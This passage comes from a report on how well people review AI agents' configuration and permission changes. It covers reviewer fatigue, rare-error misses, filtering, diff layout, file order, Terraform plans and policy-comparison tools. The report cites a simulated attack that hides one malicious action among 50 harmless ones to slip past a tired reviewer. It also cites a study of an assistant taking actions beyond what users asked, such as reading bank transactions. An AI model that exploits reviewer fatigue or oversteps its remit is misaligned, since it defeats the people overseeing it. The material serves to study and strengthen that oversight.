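The share of threats may explain some of the gap between these players and Anthropic's testers. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching for a target are more likely to miss it if it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

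Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study of breast-cancer screening by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, professionals missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when it was common in the set, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The rarity of a particular kind of target matters as well. In a game where players searched for illegal items, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So even in a company where faulty changes are fairly common, reviewers could miss a disabled alarm because they almost never see one.

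Researchers have several explanations for the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target may stop searching sooner, look straight at one and dismiss it, or let their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This surprised the team, who concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

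Noticing a wrong threshold is very different from finding a letter T, and even a fully alert reviewer could miss one. The low-prevalence effect would more likely act earlier, when the reviewer decides whether to check the change against the schedule, because checking rarely seems worthwhile after hundreds of sound changes.

### Attention as a budget

If attention runs down with use, showing people more changes could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a computer simulation, not a study of real reviewers. A guard program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. It forwards those above a threshold to a reviewer and allows the rest. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many actions the reviewer has already seen:

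reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions can therefore get through either because the guard forwards too few actions and allows dangerous ones itself, or because it forwards so many that a tired reviewer approves them.

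| Reviewer's capacity | Share forwarded at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest setting was always below full review. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard forwarded 88% of routine actions, and never when it forwarded 26%.

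As Turan points out, these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire. A reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. The assumed numbers are also far from anything researchers have measured. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. Turan also labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing a person's approval or as ones that should have been blocked, a much higher share than most teams would encounter. The model shows how forwarding less could help, but a team can't use the table to choose its own setting.

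### What a filter would have to get right

Anthropic's two rates allow a rough estimate of what a filter might achieve. Suppose agents draft 10,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful. If reviewers see every change, they are tired most of the time and catch 5% of the harmful ones, or 5 in total. If a filter forwards only a fifth of the changes, including 70 of the harmful ones, fresher reviewers catch 17% of those 70, or about 12. The number of changes, the share that are harmful and the filter's accuracy are invented, and the 5% and 17% rates come from reviews of commands, not configuration changes.

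| | Reviewers see everything | Filter forwards a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to review | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful changes among them | 100 | 70 |
| Share of those caught | 5% | 17% |
| Harmful changes stopped | 5 | 11.9 |

With the filter, reviewers see 70 of the 100 harmful changes and catch 17% of those, so about 12 are stopped, more than double the number without it. Harmful changes also become 3.5 times as common among the changes reviewers see, which might itself improve detection. But 88 still get through, including 30 that nobody reviews. Even a perfect filter would raise the number stopped only to 17 at the same detection rate, so most of the possible gain lies in helping reviewers catch more of what they see.

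The filter has to forward at least 29% of the harmful changes (5 divided by 17) to match the result without it. A filter that forwarded a random fifth of the changes would do worse than no filter, since reviewers would stop only 3.4 of the 100 harmful changes.

The averages also don't show which harmful changes the filter holds back. A filter that looks for deleted data and broad permissions, as Barrak and colleagues did, might forward 70% of harmful changes but none that disable an alarm. Forwarding every change to a protective setting would avoid this. The filter would only need to recognise what a setting is for, which is easier than judging whether its new value is wrong. But if such changes made up much more than a fifth of all changes, reviewers would be overloaded again.

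Training a filter on past approvals is also risky, because it could easily learn to stop forwarding whatever people always approve. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A filter trained on tired reviewers' decisions would hold back the changes those reviewers had stopped reading.

Finally, fewer prompts have to lead to better decisions, and the only direct test here showed no improvement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model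 screened the actions and forwarded only ten, including all seven, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven.

A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts on average, but their blocking rate was roughly 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and when it did, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Perhaps they felt protected by their rules, though Yan didn't establish why.

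The experiment was too short to test fatigue well. Eighteen prompts are unlikely to tire anyone, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. It doesn't show whether a filter would help an engineer who faces hundreds of prompts a day. Still, it is a reason for a team to measure what its reviewers catch before and after it cuts the number of prompts, rather than assume they will use the spare attention well.

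### Rotation, audits and planted errors

Yu and colleagues propose three other measures, none of which they tested. The first is to rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests. This could reduce habituation, but it would do little about overload if every reviewer already has a full queue. It could also send the backup alarm edit to someone who doesn't know about the backup schedule.

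They also suggest auditing long runs of consecutive approvals. A team would learn little from this about approval prompts, because a reviewer who approves 97% of them will approve 50 in a row about a fifth of the time by chance. It makes more sense for pull requests, where approvals are less automatic. The last proposal is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their approval rate has changed, next to data on later defects. The defect data would leave out latent errors until they did harm, so a reviewer who had approved several alarms that don't work could still have an excellent record.

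Planting known errors would avoid that problem, and is one of the few remedies that have reduced the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added extra displays that contained the letter and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. An earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which used bursts of frequent targets, also improved detection but increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Many countries already require a similar method at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and, after a correct detection, tells the screener that the weapon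 was planted.

A company could do the same with agents' changes by occasionally adding a harmful edit to the queue and telling the reviewer about it right after the review. This would also let the company measure how often its reviewers catch harmful edits, which it can't learn from its ordinary records. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Reviewers who practise only on wide-open firewall rules may get no better at noticing an alarm that cannot fire, so some of the planted edits would have to contain such alarms. The company would also have to ensure that a planted edit could never take effect, even if the reviewer approved it.

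## How does the layout of a diff affect what reviewers catch?

Planted errors may keep reviewers alert, but even alert reviewers mostly judge what is on the screen, which for a pull request is a diff. The program that generates the diff selects which lines to mark as changed, which surrounding lines to show and how to order the files, regardless of which settings protect against harm.

### How a program computes a diff

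A typical diff program compares two versions of a file line by line. It looks for the longest series of lines that occur in both versions in the same order, and treats those lines as unchanged. It marks the remaining lines of the old version as deleted and the remaining lines of the new version as added.

*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, by default looks for the smallest number of deletions and additions that turn one version of a file into the other. If the old file has the lines A, B, C, D and the new one has A, C, D, B, the longest series of lines they share in the same order is A, C, D, so Git shows B as deleted from second place and added at the end.

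A line-based diff has no category for altered or moved lines. When the backup alarm's threshold changes from 0 to 10, the two versions of the line don't match, so the diff shows one deletion and one addition. Many review tools also highlight the characters that differ, which makes this edit easy to see, though not necessarily easy to understand.

Moved text is harder to follow. Lu and colleagues describe a real case in which a developer moved three lines of code into one conditional branch and copied them into another. Git showed four deleted lines and 13 added ones, so a reviewer would have had to compare the blocks to see that much of the text was old. Skipping that comparison would be risky with settings, because a value that changed during the move has the same colour as the values that didn't.

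### What the diff leaves out

A diff normally shows only a few unchanged lines around each edit (Git's default is three on each side). Even if the backup schedule were in the same file as the alarm, 40 lines above it, the reviewer would have to expand the view to see the schedule.

Infrastructure code often takes values from a shared file, so a diff can also hide how many systems a change affects. For example, 20 databases might all use one default retention period. If someone shortens that default, the diff shows one altered line and doesn't list the databases. Tools that compute the effects of a change, such as Terraform's plan command, can show some of what the diff leaves out.

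Layout can also hide a change in meaning when all the relevant lines are visible. Many configuration files use YAML, a format in which indentation determines which block a line belongs to. In this invented example, a company keeps its backups for a year:

```diff
  backups:
    customer_database:
      schedule: nightly
    test_database:
      schedule: weekly
-   keep_days: 365
+     keep_days: 365
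```

Before the edit, the retention period belonged to the whole `backups` block and applied to both databases. The edit adds two spaces that make it part of the `test_database` block, so the customer database now uses the program's default, which might be a week. The file is still valid and the backups still run every night, so the company may not notice until it needs a copy from last spring. GitHub lets reviewers hide changes that affect only spaces, which is useful when someone has re-indented a long file but would also hide this edit.

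In the next example, the line whose meaning changes isn't marked at all. The customer database has its own retention period, and someone asks an agent to add weekly backups of a test database:

```diff
  backups:
    customer_database:
      schedule: nightly
+   test_database:
+     schedule: weekly
      keep_days: 365
```

The agent has inserted the block for the new test database one line too early, so the existing retention period now belongs to that database. The diff shows two added lines that look harmless and no deletions. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to notice the absence of a third added line, which would have given the test database its own retention period.

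### Files at the end of the list

Review tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically. In slides on his research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list.

*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6% of them, reviewers didn't comment on files in alphabetical order, which is the default. In those pull requests, the more files reviewers commented on, the closer they kept to alphabetical order. Perhaps people fall back on the default when a change is too large for them to plan their own order.

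Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people, about two thirds of them software developers, to review a change of five short Java files. They planted one defect in the first file and one in the last, without mentioning either beforehand. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions, which differed only in which faulty file came first.

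One defect was a boundary error. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave level 2 customers no discount. The other was a missing "break" statement, a common Java mistake, which made the program charge double the correct shipping cost to the UK.

| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
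|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper reports the first difference as 64% lower odds, not 64% fewer detections. The second is small enough to be due to chance, but it is in the same direction. Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so the two results can be pooled. In the pooled results, 34 people found only the defect in the first file, and 16 found only the one in the last.

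Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered more for the discount because finding that error takes more effort. An experienced reviewer can recognise a missing "break" from the shape of the code, but has to compare the discount rule with the documentation. One participant who missed the discount error said there was "not anything obviously wrong with the code". If this explanation is right, the backup alarm is more like the discount, because a reviewer can tell that a threshold of 10 is wrong only by comparing it with the schedule. But the experiment had just one defect of each kind, so some other difference between the two defects could explain the result.

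Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters said afterwards that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. A team therefore can't rely on its reviewers to notice the effect of file order and correct for it.

#### Does the effect show up in real projects?

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. With no planted defects to count, they treated a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in a commit message. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a latent bug, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position.

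That relationship is very weak, and position may not be the cause. The measure labels 57% of files as buggy, probably because it includes many fixes unrelated to the earlier review. Only a large pull request has a 30th file, and pull request size made a much bigger difference than position did. The rate was 35% for pull requests with ten files and above 59% for those with more than 20. Alphabetical position also depends on a file's name, and files with names like "core" and "utils" may differ in how often they break. Rahman, Codabux and Roy did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often people changed it, and they claim only an association.

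The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much better evidence than the study of 182 projects that position can affect whether reviewers find a defect, because the researchers knew where the defects were and randomly assigned the order. But it used only one small change, so it can't show how large the effect is in ordinary work. The study of 182 projects covers ordinary work but can't separate the effect of a file's position from that of its contents. Its weak result is consistent with position having a small effect or none.

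### Splitting a mixed change

Engineers often advise each other to put unrelated edits in separate pull requests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this advice with 28 developers and students. Participants reviewed a change to a small arcade game that covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. The change gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received it as a single pull request, and the other half received it as two, one for each purpose.

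| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in detection. Di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate.

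Screen recordings showed that participants with separate pull requests opened more of the related files, which may be why they raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer of the backup alarm would need to do the same. However, opening more files did not lead them to find more defects.

### Order and working memory

Instead of splitting a change, a tool could reorder its parts. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested a theory that reviewers work more efficiently when related parts of a change are next to each other. Fifty people, most of them professional developers, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. Each participant saw one of the large changes in an order that should be better under the theory and the other in an order that should be worse.

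The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one. But reviewers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.26). The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so the result doesn't settle the question. It doesn't contradict the finding about the last file, because Baum and colleagues varied which parts were next to each other, not which defect came last.

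Forty-five of the participants also took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that required combining information from several places, but the correlation was modest (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Scores had almost no connection with finding other defects. Time spent reviewing correlated more strongly with finding the first kind of defect (0.44), so a team would probably gain more by giving reviewers enough time than by choosing those with good memories.

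### Columns, moves and syntax trees

The experiments by Fregnan and colleagues and by Baum and colleagues both showed the old and new text in side-by-side panes, so they can't show whether reviewers would catch more or less in a single column, with the old line above the new one. For the backup alarm, the layout may not matter much, since either one puts the 0 close to the 10. A single column might be better for the re-indented retention period, because the new line visibly starts further right than the line above it. In two panes, the reader has to compare each line's distance from its own margin. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

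Other tools change how the program compares the two versions. *BDiff*, for example, recognises blocks that someone has moved or copied. Lu and colleagues tried it on 2,997 real changes to files in Python, Java and XML, a format that some configuration files use. It described changes with at least 28% fewer edits than other text-based tools, and its results scored better than the alternatives in a quality assessment that involved ten raters. The researchers did not test whether it helped reviewers find more faults. *BDiff* also ignores moves between files, and it ignores single-line moves because they produce too many false matches. Many settings take up only one line, so a reviewer could still see a moved setting as an unrelated deletion and addition.

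A syntax-aware diff converts each version into a tree of nested elements and compares the trees. In the first YAML example, the retention period is directly under `backups` in the old tree and under `test_database` in the new one. A good tool could report that the setting had moved to another block, instead of showing a line with two more spaces. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) reports that experiments with professional developers have shown that such diffs help people understand complex code changes, but that the tools sometimes describe a different edit from the one the author intended. People can understand a change and still miss a fault in it, but a reviewer who understood that the retention period had moved to another block would probably catch the indentation error.

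Syntax-aware tools also need a separate parser for each language, which is one reason, as Lu and colleagues note, most developers still use text-based diffs. Even a perfect syntax tree wouldn't help with the backup alarm, because it would only show that a number had changed from 0 to 10, which the reviewer can already see.

### The alarm edit in the eighth file

Suppose an agent submits a change of about 300 lines in eight files, a typical size for agents' work. Most of it adds monitoring for a new service, and the backup-alarm edit is in the last file. The files are listed alphabetically, so the edit is last only because its file is named `watchdog.tf`, and it would probably have been first if the file were named `alarms.tf`.

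The large changes in the experiment by Baum and colleagues are a fairly close match in size, with seven files and 233 or 490 lines. The researchers planted one type of defect, two values passed in the wrong order, in both the 31-line small change and the 490-line large one. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change but only 35% of the time in the large one. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the small review always came first and the defects were not identical.

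The alarm edit would probably be harder to catch than those swapped values. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and could find the swapped values by comparing two places on the page. The reviewer of the alarm edit has to think of checking the schedule, which is outside the diff, after reading seven other files.

#### Putting the alarm first

The simplest remedy is to move `watchdog.tf` to the top of the list. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues supports this indirectly, since it shows that a file's position can matter, but they did not test ordering files by risk. Another file would then come last, so a team would need to decide which errors would do the most harm if missed. Protective settings are a sensible choice for the top.

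Some researchers recommend showing the files with the most changed lines first. Bouraffa and colleagues cite a study in which this order put problematic files nearer the top than alphabetical order did. It would be a bad rule for the backup alarm, because a one-line edit would go to the bottom.

#### Giving the alarm its own pull request

Putting the alarm edit in a separate pull request would also solve the problem of its position in the diff, since it would be the only change there. Di Biase and colleagues tested splitting changes and found that reviewers reported fewer false positives but caught no more defects. Their two pull requests were closer in size, though, so the result may not apply to pulling a single line out of 300. A reviewer with one line to read might be more likely to ask what the number means, or might approve it in seconds because it looks trivial.

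#### Grouping related edits

Several new tools group the parts of a change by what they do instead of by file. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) describes one that puts each changed function next to the changed functions it calls. Seven developers tried both this tool and GitHub's ordinary view, and the new layout helped them orient themselves and move around the change. The study looked at navigation rather than whether developers found faults.

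This design may not suit configuration, for two reasons. Participants found changes outside functions harder to notice, and a YAML file has no functions. The tool also builds its groups only from code the author changed, so a version for settings that worked the same way would leave out the backup schedule, which the agent didn't edit.

*Natural Language Outlines for Code* (2024) proposes a feature called Virtual Split, which sorts a large change into topics and gives the reviewer a button for each. The alarm edit might get its own button, which would make it hard to overlook. But if the tool filed it under "monitoring for the new service", a reviewer might treat it as part of a routine addition. Virtual Split is a plausible remedy, but the paper's illustrations don't show whether it helps reviewers catch more.

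#### Putting the missing fact beside the setting

None of these layouts brings the schedule into view. An engineer could do that without any new tool, by writing a comment above the threshold. The comment would then appear in the diff whenever someone changed the number:

```diff
  # One backup runs per night. Any threshold above 0 disables this alarm.
- page on-call if failed_backups_last_24h > 0
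+ page on-call if failed_backups_last_24h > 10
```

This would spare the reviewer the search and the effort of remembering the schedule. The remedy is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it, and it depends on somebody keeping the comment up to date. If the company switched to hourly backups and nobody changed the comment, it could mislead a reviewer just as the outdated wiki page misled Amazon's engineer.

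## Do reviewers do better when shown what a change will do?

A program can work out from the files themselves what each change will do, so engineers don't have to maintain such comments. Terraform's plan command does this for servers and databases, and other tools do it for permissions and network traffic. Researchers have good evidence that many of these tools compute effects correctly, but much less evidence that people who see the results make better decisions.

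### What a Terraform plan shows

Terraform's plan output lists the actions that would make the running resources match the configuration files, according to *terraform plan command*, a manual page from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform. A plus sign marks a resource that Terraform will create, a minus sign marks one it will destroy, and a tilde marks one it will change in place. "-/+" marks a resource it will replace, and the last line counts the actions.

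An edit can look minor in a diff and drastic in the plan output. In a thread on HashiCorp's discussion forum, a user had added one line to encrypt an existing database. Amazon can encrypt a database of this type only when creating it, as AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* explains, so Terraform has to replace the whole database. In simplified form, the plan output for such an edit looks like this:

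```
-/+ database "customers" must be replaced
      encrypted = false -> true    (forces replacement)
      address   = "db-1" -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A reviewer who reads only the diff sees a security improvement, but the plan output shows that Terraform will destroy the customer database and build a new one. By default, Terraform destroys the old resource before creating its replacement, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. The forum user's file already contained a setting that prevents Terraform from destroying the database, so Terraform stopped with an error. The safer way to add encryption is to copy the data, encrypt the copy and restore the database from it.

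Changing a label can have the same effect, because Terraform identifies resources by their labels. In an example from HashiCorp, changing the label "my_index" to "my_index_changed" produces "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", while changing a value under the same label produces "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". IBM describes a case in which the label of a network interface lost a hyphen, from "app-01" to "app01", and warns that this kind of edit can cause significant outages.

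Terraform marks values it can't predict, such as the address of a database that doesn't exist yet, as "known after apply". If a permission refers to that database, the plan output may show the permission's entire text as unknown, leaving the reviewer nothing to check. Unknown values can also lead Terraform to propose unnecessary replacements. In *Data sources forcing replacement even though nothing has changed*, forum user cbus-guy complained that a resource "must be replaced" on every run for this reason. In *Unnecessary destruction when attributes depend on another resource that is destroyed*, another user, tmccombs, found that recreating a security certificate also destroyed and recreated address records whose contents hadn't changed. Reviewers who are used to approving unnecessary replacements may also approve one that erases a database's contents.

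The forecast can also go out of date. HashiCorp warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter the final effect, and advises users to check the plan again just before applying it. A team can avoid the problem by saving a plan, having someone review it and then applying that saved plan.

For the backup alarm, the plan output adds almost nothing to the diff. It shows what Terraform will do to the alarm, but Terraform has no model of how often backups run or fail, so it can't predict whether the alarm will ever fire. The plan output also doesn't show who depends on a permission. If a change removes a permission that only a yearly recovery drill uses, the removal looks routine in the plan output, and the company may discover the mistake during an emergency.

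No published experiment seems to have compared reviewers who had plan output with reviewers who didn't. Plan output would probably help most with forced replacements, where a single word reveals damage that the diff doesn't show, provided the reviewer reads far enough down a long list to see it.

### Searching for a request that only one policy allows

Permissions are easier to analyse than alarms because a policy either allows or refuses each request. A program can therefore compare two policies by looking for requests they treat differently, a method known as change-impact analysis.

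Take an example adapted from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. A company lets its engineers start and stop servers, but only servers tagged with their own name. An edit removes the condition about the tag. The program first translates each policy into a logical statement about a request:

- Old policy: the action is "start" or "stop", **and** the server's owner is the person asking.
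- New policy: the action is "start" or "stop".

The program then searches for a request that satisfies the new statement but not the old one. Any such request must be to "start" or "stop" a server owned by someone other than the person asking. A request by Ana to stop Ben's server fits, so the edit grants new access. The program also searches for a request that the old policy allowed and the new one refuses. No such request can exist, so nobody loses access.

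| Request | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stops Ana's server | Allows | Allows |
| Ana stops Ben's server | Refuses | Allows |
| Ana deletes Ben's server | Refuses | Refuses |

Testing a few requests might miss the middle row. A logical solver, a program that either finds values that make a statement true or proves that none exist, covers every possible request at once. Its result also doesn't depend on how the change looks. The diff for this edit contains only deletions, so a hurried reviewer could think it reduces access.

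#### Margrave and the teaching assistants

Margrave was an early tool for this. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated it on a university's rules for grades. Faculty could assign and view both internal grades and external grades, which were the official results. The university then wanted teaching assistants to handle only internal grades, but a careless draft gave them all the rights of faculty.

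Margrave compared the two versions and found eight kinds of request that the new one allowed and the old one didn't. These were four new powers, each listed once for assistants who were also students and once for those who weren't. Assistants could now assign and view both internal and external grades. The two powers over external grades were mistakes. After the researchers corrected the draft, the list contained only the two intended powers.

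Once Margrave had translated the rules of a real conference-management system, it computed the differences between two versions in 2 milliseconds. Fisler and colleagues assumed that people would make good use of the result, but didn't test this. They wrote that "a vigilant user would immediately notice something awry" about the external grades. They acknowledged that Margrave's output, which showed each difference as a row of zeros and ones such as "00100101", was not refined enough for end users.

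#### A pass or a fail

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now sells a similar check for its own permissions. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check translates the old and new policies into logic and fails the new one if it grants any access the old one didn't. In the rare cases where the solver can't reach an answer, the check fails the new policy to be safe. A company can run the check on every pull request and post any failure as a comment for the reviewer.

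AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and look harder at the rest. This could save attention for the changes that need it, but reviewers might wrongly assume that any repair that passes has worked. In an example from Alsaid and colleagues, a repair moved an unrestricted permission to another part of the policy. It would pass because it grants nothing that the original didn't. A search for requests that the old policy allowed and the new one refuses would expose the failed repair, because it would find none.

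Comparing a policy only with its previous version also won't reveal access that was too broad from the start. AWS lets customers compare the policy with a fixed upper limit on access instead, or list actions that no policy may allow. In one AWS example, a policy fails the check because it would let its holder switch off the company's audit log.

When a policy fails, the check identifies one responsible statement at a time. Unlike Margrave, it doesn't list the requests that have become possible, so the reviewer still has to work out what the statement allows. It also analyses only the policies it is given, so it can't determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

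#### The same search on the backup alarm

None of these tools covers alarms, but the method would work well for the backup alarm. The old rule pages someone if the number of failures is above 0, and the new rule does so if it is above 10. A search for failure counts that trigger only the old rule would return 1 to 10. A review tool could print "no longer pages anyone when 1 to 10 backups fail in a day" next to the edit, which reviewers would be more likely to question than "0 -> 10".

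If the tool were also told that the number of failures can't exceed 1, it could search for a number that triggers the new rule, find none, and report that the alarm can never fire. Margrave accepts such facts as "environment constraints". In the university example, one constraint was that nobody is both a student and a faculty member. For the alarm, an engineer would have to supply the limit on failures, or the tool would have to derive it from the schedule file.

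### How well people read policies

The best evidence on whether people benefit comes from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025). It presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that computes exactly which files a policy gives access to and writes the answer as a text pattern. Because the exact pattern is often unreadable, a language model shortens it. The tool then measures how closely the short pattern matches the exact one, and shows the exact one if the match is too poor.

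In the study, 41 graduate students and software engineers, who had moderate experience with Amazon's permissions on average, did two tasks. In the first, they examined a policy in which several narrow statements distracted from one that opened all of a company's storage. In the second, they compared two policies and listed any access that had been added or removed. Everyone did both tasks using the raw policy text, then repeated them with the tool.

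| Question | Correct from the raw text | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy give access to? | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Name one accessible path outside the reports storage | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Which paths became accessible? | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| Which paths stopped being accessible? | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The biggest gains are in the last two rows, but the correct answer to both questions was "none" because the two policies meant the same thing despite their different wording. More than half of the participants who read the raw text therefore reported changes that didn't exist, and the tool prevented nearly all of these false alarms. The paper's conclusion describes this as an improvement in "fault detection", which is misleading because the comparison contained no fault. The result doesn't show how many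 people would have missed a real new grant.

The first row is closer to that question. With only the text of the over-broad policy, 16 of the 41 participants couldn't list everything it exposed, even though they were asked to. With the tool, all of them could. But the tool displayed the answer, so participants could copy it without thinking, and six people still failed to name a single path outside the reports storage.

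The fixed order probably exaggerates the gains, since participants had already seen each policy once. To estimate by how much, Vatsa and colleagues used the question about a path outside the reports storage, where wrong answers fell from 12 to 6, and assumed that practice explained the whole improvement. If practice also halved the errors on the last question, 28 or 29 people would have answered it correctly the second time, but 38 did. This adjustment is rough, because practice may help more with some questions than with others, but the tool likely accounts for much of the improvement on the last question.

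Participants also never had to approve or refuse anything. Someone can describe a permission correctly and still approve it, just as the radiation therapist named every planted error and then approved the scans.

#### Accurate summaries can be unreadable

Vatsa and colleagues also tested the summaries themselves on pairs of Amazon policies. In 340 pairs, the altered version allowed something that the original didn't and the model produced a valid short pattern for the new access. The pattern matched the exact one in 298 cases (88%) and had little or no overlap with it in 25 (7%).

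The tool can catch those 25 by comparing the short pattern with the exact one, and it then gives the reviewer the exact one. This guarantees a correct answer, but in the hardest cases that answer may be unreadable. In an example about a musician who publishes some songs, the exact pattern had more than 4,000 characters, while a good short version fitted on one line.

The summaries also list only the files involved. They don't show who gains access or whether that person can read a file or delete it, although the researchers believe they could extend the method to show both.

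### Comparing where network traffic goes

Later work on *Margrave* extended the tool to policies that interact, such as those in a network's routers. Interactions are the main difficulty with networks. The path of a message depends on the combined settings of many routers, so a reviewer can understand every changed line and still not know where the traffic will go.

Tools such as Batfish read every device's settings, simulate how the network would forward traffic, and check the result before anyone applies a change. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced Batfish, reports that it found many violations of three expected properties in two large university networks. The operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day. Batfish's developers have since made it about a thousand times faster, and it can analyse networks with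 thousands of devices within minutes (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*).

Checking the new network alone can confirm general rules, such as "never block this kind of traffic", but can't show whether a change had side effects that no rule covers. To find those, engineers need to compare the network before and after the change. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at a large cloud provider do this by hand. A simulator computes the path of all recent traffic under the old and new settings, and the engineers read through a list of every group of traffic whose path would differ.

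#### Four attempts in three weeks

In one change, the engineers wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B. This example shows both the value and the limits of such a list.

Their first attempt had no effect, because routers in region B had a setting that the engineers for region A didn't know about. The second moved the traffic, but a typing mistake also rerouted other traffic that should have stayed put. After the third attempt fixed the mistake, the engineers noticed that the traffic they had moved was bouncing back into region B. An old error in the link settings, harmless until traffic took that route, was sending it back. The same problem had been in the list after the second attempt, but the engineers had missed it among all the paths altered by the typing mistake. The fourth attempt worked, three weeks after they started.

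The diff would have revealed few of these problems, so the computed effects helped. But the engineers also overlooked a fault that was on the list. Lists at this company range from tens of differences to more than 10,000, and an experienced engineer can check only tens of groups a day, so engineers sometimes check only a sample. Xu and colleagues add that a missing intended change is harder to notice than an unwanted one.

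The list also covers only traffic that crossed the network in the past hour. Engineers prefer this because it keeps the list short and focused on traffic that matters. But it could be a serious gap for a safeguard, because a route used only in emergencies might not appear.

#### Stating what should change

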